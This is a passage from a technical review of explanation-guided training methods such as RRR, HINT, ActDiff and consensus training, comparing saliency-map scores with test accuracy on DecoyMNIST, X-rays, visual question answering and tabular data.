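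A small fully connected network that scored 96% on ordinary test digits scored only 55% on this test. With the RRR penalty on the squares, its accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

Friedrich and colleagues used a small convolutional network, which was harder to fool. They scored the heat maps with the wrong-reason score from an earlier comparison by Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*:

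$$\text{WR} = \frac{\sum_p M_p \, b_\alpha(\tilde{A}_p)}{\sum_p M_p}$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is the heat map with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled between 0 and 1. The function $b_\alpha$ is 1 for values above the threshold $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold can be the average pixel value over all the maps in the test set. On DecoyMNIST, the score is then the share of the square's 16 pixels with heat map values above that average, and lower is better.

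A pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the brightest pixel. Negative importance doesn't count, so a square that strongly lowers the predicted digit's logit can score zero. Like localisation, the score describes where importance falls on the map and doesn't test the network's behaviour.

### Scores on DecoyMNIST

The table shows average wrong-reason scores over five runs, in per cent, next to accuracy on the test images. A network trained on digits without squares had 98.8% accuracy.

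| Training | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9% |
| RRR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8% |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4% |
| RBR | 2.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 99.1% |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 6.8 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 97.1% |
| HINT | 21.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 96.6% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 98.9% |

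RRR reduced the scores for input gradients and integrated gradients, which belong to the same family, to 0.0. It left Grad-CAM at 13.3 and LIME at 32.1. RRR-G did best on Grad-CAM, the method it targets, and left integrated gradients at 21.0. Friedrich and colleagues emphasise this pattern.

RRR also cut the Grad-CAM score by about two thirds and the LIME score by almost half, although it used neither method in training. Counterexamples, which optimise no saliency method, lowered all four scores and did nearly as well as RRR on Grad-CAM and LIME. A change in what the network uses therefore seems enough to explain RRR's gains on those two methods. The penalty itself made a difference mainly on the input-gradient methods, where RRR scored 0.0 and counterexamples scored 7.3 and 19.0.

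CDEP's accuracy gain on DecoyMNIST came from something other than the information about where the decoy was. In the 2022 comparison, Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks that covered neither the digit nor the decoy square. These should have made no difference, yet CDEP still gained 17.8 points of accuracy, against 18.2 with the correct masks. RRR gained 3.3 points with the misplaced masks, well within the variation between runs.

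### Whether the network still uses the decoy

Friedrich and colleagues take the remaining scores as evidence that the networks still rely on wrong reasons, though they add that the saliency methods themselves may be unreliable. Test accuracy gives some support to the idea that the methods are unreliable. A network that used the square's shade to identify the digit would often be wrong on the test images, where the shades are random. With RRR, RRR-G and RBR, accuracy recovered from 78.9% to between 97.4% and 99.1%. These accuracies are slightly inflated because the 2022 comparison chose the strength of each penalty by its test accuracy, but that effect is far too small to explain the recovery.

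LIME could produce a score of about 30 for a square that has no effect. It gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so if the whole square lies in one patch, each image counts as 0% or 100%. An average of 32.1 would then mean that the patch was brighter than average in about a third of the images. A patch that doesn't affect the network gets a small random value, which is positive about half the time and exceeds the threshold less often, so it could plausibly do so in a third of the images by chance.

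Grad-CAM has its own source of error. Its map is a small grid enlarged to fit the picture, so importance at the edge of a digit can spread into the corner.

HINT's results show the risk of relying on accuracy alone. Its network reached 96.6% accuracy, but its scores stayed close to those of ordinary training for three of the four saliency methods and got worse for Grad-CAM. (The 2022 comparison gives 11.9 instead of 21.9 for input gradients, with the same figures for Grad-CAM and LIME.) HINT rewards importance on the digit but doesn't penalise importance on the square, so its network may still respond to the square, though too weakly to change many answers. Accuracy doesn't measure such a response, because accuracy changes only when the predicted class does.

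Two measurements would settle how much of the remaining importance is real:

- *Altering the decoy directly.* Changing the shade of the square in a single image, with everything else fixed, would show how far the logits move. The random shades in the test set do alter the decoy, but Friedrich and colleagues report the effect only as accuracy over the whole set.
- *Scoring a network that has no reason to use the decoy.* If its LIME score were also about 32, the score after RRR would tell us nothing about RRR. Both studies give the accuracy of a network trained without decoys, but neither gives its wrong-reason scores.

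For the second measurement, it would be better to train the comparison network on squares with random shades. A network that wasn't trained on grey squares might react to one as an unfamiliar object, which would raise the score for a different reason.

### Zero gradient at the training images

A gradient penalty can also fail in the opposite way, by cleaning up the map while the network still uses the decoy. The penalty applies only at the training images, and in DecoyMNIST their squares have only ten shades (30, 55, 80 and so on up to 255). A network's response to the shade could be flat at each of these values and steep in between. Its gradient on the square would then be zero for every training image, although it could still use the shade to predict the digit.

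Integrated gradients should reveal a staircase, because the path from a black image to the input image crosses the steps. RRR's score of 0.0 for integrated gradients is therefore more reassuring than its 0.0 for input gradients.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves that a version of this problem occurs in a simple regression model with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. The model's output can change with the irrelevant feature even if the slope along that feature is zero at every training point. Only strong smoothing of the whole function keeps this change small, and smoothing also makes it harder to fit the relevant feature.

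In a harder version of Decoy-MNIST, the decoy fills half of each image and randomly swaps sides with the digit. In the test images, the decoy indicates a different digit. Accuracy was 15.1% without a penalty and 72.5% with the gradient penalty. Even with the penalty, accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%, although the median size of the gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023.

Heo and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with training that limits how much the output can change when the decoy pixels vary within a set range. The network trained this way had a similar accuracy, 68.1%, but its median gradient on the decoy was 6.7, almost 3,000 times as large as with the penalty. The ratio of the gradient on the decoy to the gradient on the digit half was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the other training, so the penalty had evidently weakened the response to the digit as well. Using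 both together raised accuracy to 96.9% overall and 95.0% for the digit the network classified least accurately.

Penalising integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient brought accuracy to only 26.7% on this dataset, so a method that explains a trained network better is not necessarily a better training signal.

### Clothing and skin lesions

DecoyFMNIST adds the same squares to small pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify than digits. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 58.3%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained without squares.

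| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 58.3% |
| RRR | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 89.4% |
| RRR-G | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 | 78.6% |
| RBR | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 87.6% |
| CDEP | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 76.7% |
| HINT | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 58.2% |
| Counterexamples | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 87.7% |

Integrated gradients fell from 38.9 to 28.8 with RRR-G and to 20.8 with counterexamples, while HINT left it at 38.3.

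Someone who judged these networks by Grad-CAM alone would choose RRR-G, whose accuracy is 11 points below RRR's. Part of that gap is unrelated to the decoy, since RRR-G also fitted the training images less well (90.2% against 98.7%). The same person would also rank CDEP below ordinary training, although CDEP raised accuracy by 18 points.

LIME, which none of the penalties targeted, ranks the networks in almost the same order as test accuracy. The only exception is HINT and ordinary training, whose accuracies differ by 0.1 points. With only seven networks, the agreement could be partly luck, and the order is less clear on DecoyMNIST. Still, it suggests LIME's scores can be useful for comparing networks even when they are too high in absolute terms.

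The 2022 comparison also covered photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear beside many of the harmless lesions and none of the cancers. RRR-G lowered the wrong-reason score on the patches from 35.2 to 0.9 for Grad-CAM, from 33.2 to 11.9 for input gradients, and from 63.6 to 34.7 for LIME. This is an improvement across three method families by the standard of the methods-by-models table.

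The network's behaviour hardly changed, however. After ordinary training, accuracy was 93.0% on a test set whose harmless lesions had patches and 88.4% on one whose harmless lesions had none. With RRR-G the figures were 92.3% and 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues see the gap as a sign that the networks still use the patches to some extent. The gap is weak evidence of this, because the photographs with patches may be easier, as Heo and colleagues suspect. But the maps from all three methods may still have improved much more than the network's use of evidence did. Counterexamples barely changed the scores on these photographs.

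Results for the same penalty also vary between studies of skin lesions. Rieger and colleagues found that RRR made a classifier clearly worse at ranking cancers above harmless lesions without patches. The area under the curve fell from 0.87 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but memory limits had kept them from tuning RRR properly. Heo and colleagues used a smaller network and found that RRR raised accuracy in the worst group of images from 55.9% to 60.2%.

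### Combined penalties

If each penalty mainly improves its own saliency method, an obvious remedy is to use several at once. Friedrich and colleagues added the penalties together, each with its own weight. These are some of their results on DecoyMNIST:

| Training | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR + RRR-G | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 98.1% |
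| RRR + RBR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 31.0 | 98.9% |
| RRR + RRR-G + RBR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 27.9 | 98.3% |
| RRR + HINT | 0.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 27.4 | 94.4% |

The maps improve, but each added penalty leaves fewer methods for judging the result. With RRR and RRR-G together, only LIME comes from a family that the training didn't use, and its score fell only from 32.1 to 29.6. Accuracy was slightly lower than with RRR alone. RRR with HINT has the lowest LIME score in the table, so choosing between these networks by their heat maps would favour it, but it also has the lowest accuracy, more than four points below RRR alone.

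On DecoyFMNIST, accuracy was 78.6% with RRR-G alone, 89.4% with RRR alone and 86.9% with the two combined. Adding RBR to the combination raised accuracy to 88.4%. The wrong-reason scores with all three were 0.0 for both gradient methods, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 25.6 for LIME.

The penalties slow training considerably. In the 2022 comparison, training on DecoyMNIST took 96 seconds without a correction, 178 with counterexamples, 291 with RRR-G, 492 with RRR and 1,009 with RBR. If the extra times add up, the triple penalty would take about 1,600 seconds, nearly 17 times as long as ordinary training. The penalty weights also need tuning. The best values for single penalties ranged from 1 for RRR-G to a million for CDEP, and some settings made training collapse. Counterexamples had none of these problems and reached 98.9% accuracy, though they need more marked images than RRR does.

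### Larger networks and direct tests of behaviour

More recent work relies less on heat maps to check whether a correction succeeded. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that saliency maps are often poor proxies for a model's behaviour. It instead tests whether the trained models stay accurate on additional datasets where the same rules determine the answer.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used both kinds of test on larger networks, a ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background tied to the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

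Two of their corrections act on the plain gradient. One penalises importance outside the object, and the other rewards a match between the map and the object's outline. A third uses no saliency method and trains the network on extra copies of the images that show only the object. To measure the networks' behaviour, they randomised the shortcut in the test images, as in DecoyMNIST, and showed the networks the object alone and the shortcut alone.

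The gradient corrections increased the share of importance on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. It worked best for squares and backgrounds, which are easy to cut away from the object, and less well for the tint, which also covers the object. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each correction's strength based on its accuracy with random shortcuts, so the gradient corrections' small accuracy gains are, if anything, overestimates.

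The study used six saliency methods to judge the maps. The gains carried over well from the plain gradient to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but only weakly and inconsistently to LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time. This agrees with the RRR results for the input-gradient family on DecoyMNIST. The six methods did not include Grad-CAM, so the study can't confirm the results for layer activations.

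Deletion tests gave a third result. Training on the object alone often lowered the ResNet-18's deletion scores. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, scores fell for all six saliency methods, even though the network had become more accurate and relied more on the object. As with saliency-guided training, familiarity with missing pixels may have contributed. But Dembinsky and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they added noise to the pixels instead of replacing them, so this familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

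Earlier research had shown that networks can be deliberately trained to produce false heat maps with little change in their predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues found a milder mismatch between maps and behaviour when they combined all their corrections on images whose corner square matched the class 95% of the time. The ResNet-18 became more accurate, relied less on the square and produced maps that concentrated more on the object. But its deletion scores fell, which suggests that the maps had moved further towards the object than the network's behaviour had.

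## Training with expert masks and with random ones

Experts can often mark where the evidence in an image lies, and several training methods use these masks to make a network ignore the rest. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found little connection on X-rays between heat maps moving onto the marked region and better predictions on new data. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) replaced the human markings with random ones, and accuracy improved just as much.

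### X-rays with a false cue

Viviano and colleagues used three datasets in which a false cue goes with one class in training and mostly with the other class in the test:

- *Crosses.* The class depends on whether an artificial picture contains one cross or two. A small box in the bottom left or bottom right corner also gives the class away.
- *Enlarged hearts.* The chest X-rays come from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. The mask is a circle that excludes the edges of the image, where the collections differ visibly.
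- *Pneumonia.* The false cue is whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The masks are boxes that experts drew around the signs of disease.

They tried five ways of using the masks. RRR and the related method GradMask penalise input gradients outside the mask. The other three use no saliency method. One trains on images whose pixels outside the mask have been shuffled. ActDiff gives the network both the intact image $x$ and the shuffled version $\tilde{x}$, and adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert o(\tilde{x}) - o(x) \rVert$ on the difference between the network's internal features $o$ for the two. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to predict from the features whether the image was shuffled, and the classifier learns to prevent this.

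To score a heat map, Viviano and colleagues kept as many of its brightest pixels as the mask contains. They then divided the area these pixels share with the mask by the total area the two cover. The table shows this overlap for two of their three saliency methods, next to the area under the curve (AUC) on the test images. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the network follows the false cue. Each figure is an average over ten networks.

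| Training | Heart: AUC | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, occlusion | Pneumonia: AUC | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled outside mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
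| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

On the heart images, ActDiff greatly improved the maps of both methods and of integrated gradients (from 0.33 to 0.58 for the latter). It used none of these methods in training, so the improvement is explanation-agnostic. But it raised AUC by only 0.03, while training on shuffled images raised it by 0.07 with slightly worse maps. On the pneumonia images, ActDiff had the best AUC but one of the two lowest occlusion overlaps. GradMask had the best gradient maps but performed at chance.

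The crosses gave the expected result. Ordinary networks got an AUC of 0, and overlap and AUC rose together. But even on the crosses, the networks trained on shuffled images classified well while their maps still marked the box.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt whether saliency maps can diagnose overfitting, though they acknowledge that their samples were small and the shifts between training and test were large. Another difficulty is that a random map's overlap score depends on the size of the mask. If the mask covers a share $m$ of the image, a random map scores about $m/(2-m)$, which is 0.33 for half the image and 0.05 for a tenth. If the pneumonia boxes cover about a tenth, many of the pneumonia maps were hardly better than random, and a relationship with AUC would be hard to detect.

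It is also unclear how much of the pneumonia gain came from the masks. In an additional search for good settings, ActDiff reached an AUC of 0.71 with a penalty weight of about $10^{-12}$. A penalty that small can hardly have affected the network, although Viviano and colleagues suspect that even a tiny weight has a strong effect when the masks are small. ActDiff's learning rate was almost 600 times lower than the rate for ordinary training, which may explain part of the gain, although the search for the ordinary network covered equally low rates and selected a higher one.

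The main results also depended on choosing the settings on validation images in which the false cue was already reversed. When the validation images had the same false cue as the training images, ActDiff scored 0.33 on pneumonia and ordinary training scored 0.37. On the heart images, training on shuffled images still helped (0.78 against 0.64).

### Irrelevant and random cues

Shrestha and colleagues studied visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about a photograph. In the dataset VQA-CPv2, the usual answers differ between training and test. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test, so a network that guesses from the wording of the question does badly on the test.

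Two methods had improved accuracy on this test by training networks to use the image regions that people consider relevant. HINT ranks the regions by the gradient of the correct answer and penalises differences from the human ranking. SCR penalises the network if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the most important region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the correct one. *Taking a HINT* (2019) presented example maps in which the trained network used more appropriate regions. Shrestha and colleagues object that anyone can find such examples, and can just as easily find correct answers whose maps highlight the wrong regions.

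The control kept each method's loss and changed only the cues. Irrelevant cues were the human scores reversed, so a region with importance 0.9 got 0.1. Random cues were numbers between 0 and 1, drawn for each region either once or again on every pass through the data.

| Cues | HINT: training accuracy | HINT: test accuracy | SCR: training accuracy | SCR: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
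| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

HINT gained 8.1 points with human cues and 7.9 with the reverse of those cues. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant, and any two versions were both right or both wrong on at least about 90% of the questions.

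Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the added loss stops the network from fitting the training data too closely. This weakens the network's learned bias towards "no", which helps when "yes" is more common. Three further results support this account. Training accuracy fell in every version. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% with both methods. A penalty that used no cues and treated every possible answer as wrong, applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% on the VQA-CPv2 test.

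### What random cues can separate

A network trained with random cues has the same extra loss and extra training as one trained with human cues, but it gets no information about where the evidence is. If a gain remains when random cues replace human ones, it can't depend on that information, even if the new heat maps look convincing.

The random-cue control addresses the accuracy gain, but the maps may still have changed. The rank correlation between HINT's gradients and human importance was 0.10 with human cues, about 0.05 with random cues, and 0.01 for the ordinary network. This improvement in the maps is small, and overall accuracy did not depend on it.

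Differences between question types can also cancel out in overall accuracy. With SCR, random cues did better than human cues on yes-or-no questions (74.7% against 70.3%) but worse on open-ended questions (45.1% against 48.0%). The human cues may therefore have helped on questions that required looking at the picture.

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) later found an accuracy gain that random cues did not reproduce. Their method trains the network to answer from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when given only unimportant ones, and to match its gradients to human importance. On artificial scenes with shifted answer frequencies, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with human cues and fell to 33.3% with random ones.

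The drop shows that random cues can hurt performance, since this loss trains the network to answer from arbitrary regions and to give uncertain answers from the rest. A fairer comparison is a network trained on random subsets of regions without any cues, similar to the random input masking described earlier. It reached 39.1%, 4.7 points below VisFIS. Training with only the human-marked regions kept, without the other parts of the loss, gave 40.9%. Random masking therefore achieved more than half of that method's gain over the ordinary network.

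VisFIS was more accurate than the ordinary network, even though its maps had a lower rank correlation with human importance (0.23 versus 0.29). Across individual predictions, Ying and colleagues found that human-like maps went with correct answers when the maps were also faithful by deletion tests, but found essentially no relationship for unfaithful maps.

### False cues without a location, and faulty masks

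One reply to the X-ray results, which Viviano and colleagues raise themselves, is that a false cue may not be confined to one part of the image. Two hospitals' machines can produce different contrast or texture over the whole image, including the lungs. A network can learn such a feature inside the mask and then respond to it everywhere, so the mask doesn't remove the cue or keep the saliency map inside the marked region. The colour tint that Dembinsky and colleagues used was a similar cue.

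Another possibility is that the masks were too crude. The circle on the heart images excludes the edges but doesn't mark the heart. Hong and colleagues argue that the network can still learn false cues if a mask includes background, and loses useful evidence if the mask omits part of the object. They prove that the best possible predictor using only part of the relevant evidence can't have a lower expected error than the best one using all of it.

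They also used two kinds of mask to obscure the background in test photographs. All five types of network they tested were more accurate with masks from a small network trained for the task than with masks from SAM, a general segmentation model. This shows that the learned masks kept more of what the classifiers needed, but not that they are better for training.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) provides more direct evidence. Networks for visual question answering often receive a list of detected objects instead of pixels. Only 30% of the training questions used from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, came with a list containing all the objects and attributes needed for an answer. Matching human cues to detected objects by location also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were.

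Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and matched the cues by content. They then tested on questions with shifted answer frequencies and complete visual information. VisFIS improved accuracy on these questions by 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 when trained on the faulty data. With the same corrected data but cues matched by location, the gain was 3.9 points, so the accuracy of the cues mattered. They did not include random cues, which might have produced some of the remaining gain. The corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where people's questions refer less directly to particular objects.

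Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, add that networks can use shortcuts even in tests with a shifted answer distribution. They think this explains why the relationship between using the right image regions and accuracy has been so hard to establish.

### Text classifiers that use the marked words

Better masks would not show whether people mark the evidence most useful to a network. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained film-review classifiers to agree with words that people had marked, and evaluated them with saliency methods not used in training. Their agreement score is 100 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one, and averages 50 for random rankings.

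Training on the attention weights of the top layer raised the score for those weights from 35.6 to 78.6. The score for input times gradient stayed at about 51, and the score for DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through all layers, stayed at about 58. The classifier did somewhat better on reviews from other sources but showed little sign of relying more on the marked words.

Ferreira and colleagues then required close agreement for attention rollout, which covers every layer. This time the held-out methods improved too, with DecompX rising from 57.5 to 81.3. This is the best evidence in this section that a network relied more on what people had marked. However, performance fell on all four outside collections of reviews, for example from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp. The study had no random-word control, so the strict constraint itself could have caused part of the drop.

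### Salience-based training since 2025

Recent studies mostly judge human-guided training by its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, worked with two-class problems and CAM heat maps. The usual method pulls the map for the true class towards a human map. They also used the map for the false class, in three ways:

- *Difference.* The true-class map minus the false-class map should match the human map.
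- *Per class.* The true-class map should match the human map, and the false-class map its inverse.
- *Contrast.* The true-class map should match the human map, and the false-class map should match the inverse of the true-class map.

| Task (AUC) | True class only | Difference | Per class | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| Fake irises, new types | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
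| Artificial faces, new generators | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |

The only large gain is on artificial faces. The iris gain of 0.004 is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.09. All four columns use human maps, so they can't show whether human maps are better than random ones. Piland and colleagues also didn't check the networks with a held-out saliency method.

They did train some networks to match a false human map that marked the edges of the image. Most of the true-class maps moved to the edges, while the difference maps still showed the chest or face. Here too, the penalty mainly moved the map it targeted. The comparison doesn't include the AUC of these networks, which would have been a useful irrelevant-mask control.

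Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, used the model's own saliency maps instead of human ones. They obscured the regions that a saliency method marked as decisive and trained the model to recognise the object from what was left. They compared regions chosen by Grad-CAM with those chosen by LIMA, which searches for a small set of regions sufficient for the prediction. They also adapted LIMA to look for regions whose removal favours a rival class. The table shows accuracy for a version of CLIP trained on ImageNet and tested on ordinary photographs and on artistic renditions.

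| Training | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.44% | 31.63% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.57% | 31.72% |
| LIMA | 71.78% | 32.03% |
| LIMA with a rival class | 72.35% | 34.77% |
| The same, with a new way of filling regions | 77.14% | 49.67% |

The choice between Grad-CAM and LIMA made little difference. By far the largest gain came from filling the obscured regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average content. Obscuring random regions with the same filling might have produced much of that gain, but Chen and colleagues did not include this in the comparison. They also did not use a held-out saliency method to measure whether the maps improved.

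The source of the human map can matter more. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect fake or altered irises and tested each on a type of attack it had not seen. With the threshold set to reject 1% of real, healthy eyes, ordinary networks missed 77.8% of attacks on average. Training with outlines of the iris raised the miss rate by 1.2 percentage points and training with hand-drawn annotations raised it by 1.1 to 2.5 points, while training with maps of where people looked lowered it by 8.2 to 10.6 points. Blurring the annotations until they were as diffuse as the gaze maps did not help, so diffuseness alone doesn't explain the difference.

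Dowling and colleagues did not use a random-mask control or a held-out saliency method. The iris outlines and annotations show that not every plausible mask helps, but gaze maps may share a general shape that works well as a regulariser. Training each image with the gaze map for a different eye would test this, because the maps would keep their typical shape but no longer match the image.

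## Training a model so that saliency methods agree

Consensus training uses one saliency method's heat map as the target for another's, so its penalty needs no human markings. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict well and to give similar scores under two saliency methods. Agreement also rose between methods that the training had not used. It is harder to tell whether the scores became more accurate, because two methods can agree on scores that are wrong or uninformative.

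### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. In a second study, participants had to decide which of two conflicting explanations to rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

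The interviewees mostly didn't mind that the raw scores differed, since each method has its own scale. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Many also checked whether one particular feature outranked another, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six metrics. The first four look only at each method's top $k$ features by magnitude:

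- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that both methods have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only common features that have the same rank.
- Sign agreement counts only common features that have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

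For example, a linear model could predict whether the houses in a district are expensive. The values below are in standard deviations from the average district, so an average district's values are all zero.

| Feature (invented data) | Value | Gradient | Rank | Input times gradient | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Distance to the coast | 0.5 | −3 | 2 | −1.5 | 3 |
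| Rooms per house | −1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Age of the houses | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

With $k = 3$, feature agreement is 100%, sign agreement is 67%, and rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 33%. The methods rank five of the six feature pairs in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 83%. The rank correlation is 0.8.

The metrics also have different chance levels. Two random rankings agree on the order of half of all pairs on average. Two random top-five lists from seven features share 71% of their entries on average, and never less than 60%. Krishna and colleagues used top-five lists for criminal-justice records with seven features. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher there than the other metrics, as one would expect from chance alone.

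Both columns of scores in the housing example are correct. The gradient measures sensitivity, while input times gradient measures contribution relative to an average district. Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that methods disagree mostly because they measure different things like this, and less because they differ in quality. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if the plain gradient and KernelSHAP agreed. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, remove features in the same way, and run for long enough to be precise. Only disagreement that remains after these checks counts as substantive.

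### The consensus loss

Schwarzschild and colleagues print their loss as

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\big(\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\big)$$

The task loss is cross-entropy. The Pearson correlation $p$ compares the two methods' raw scores, and the Spearman correlation $s$ compares their rankings by magnitude. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations.

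Training minimises the loss, so this formula would push both correlations towards −1 and make the methods disagree. The agreement term needs a minus sign. Adding a constant so that full agreement costs nothing gives

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\big(1 - \mu\, s - (1-\mu)\, p\big)$$

Agreement did rise in the experiments, so the mistake is most likely only in the printed formula.

In the housing example, $s$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.68. With $\mu = 0.75$, the value in most of the experiments, their weighted average is 0.77. The corrected term in brackets is therefore 0.23, and the printed term is 0.77. If the methods agreed completely, the corrected term would fall to 0 and the printed term would rise to 1.

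Schwarzschild and colleagues use both correlations because each can miss disagreements that the other detects. Ranking by magnitude ignores signs, and they give an example in which $s$ is 1.00 but $p$ is −0.83. The Pearson correlation can be close to 1 even when the methods rank features with similar scores in a different order. Exact ranks change in jumps and provide no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth approximation to them.

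### Two versions of integrated gradients

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained for agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The usual formula for integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, but they describe the method only as the average gradient along a path. Both versions are in use. According to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation, Captum, a software library of saliency methods, includes the multiplication by default but lets users turn it off.

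The choice changes what the loss penalizes. In the housing model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so without the multiplication it equals the average gradient and the agreement term is 0. With the multiplication and an average district as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the same scores as input times gradient, and the agreement term is 0.23 even though the model is linear.

The results suggest that Schwarzschild and colleagues left out the multiplication. Their two methods, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, already had a pairwise rank agreement of 87% on California Housing after ordinary training. Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, consistently found that integrated gradients disagreed strongly with the plain gradient on tabular data and agreed strongly with input times gradient, which suggests that they kept the multiplication. In the random-feature check described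 below, Schwarzschild and colleagues' integrated gradients also behaved like the plain gradient and very differently from input times gradient. This evidence is indirect, but it implies that the loss compared the slope at the input with the average slope along the path to it.

### Agreement and accuracy on three datasets

The experiments used three tabular datasets with two classes each and networks with three hidden layers of 100 units. The table shows test accuracy, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.75$ for consensus training.

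| Dataset | Features | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | Consensus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 6 | 74.35% | 79.07% | 79.01% |
| California Housing | 7 | 81.54% | 84.86% | 83.16% |
| Electricity | 7 | 73.34% | 81.30% | 80.07% |

On California Housing, consensus training raised pairwise rank agreement between the trained methods from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, both held out of training, rose from 56%, barely above chance, to 79%. Seven features form 21 pairs, so these two methods initially conflicted on about nine pairs and afterward on between four and five. LIME is a perturbation method, so the gain extends beyond the input-gradient family. Schwarzschild and colleagues report higher agreement for every pair of their six methods on all six metrics.

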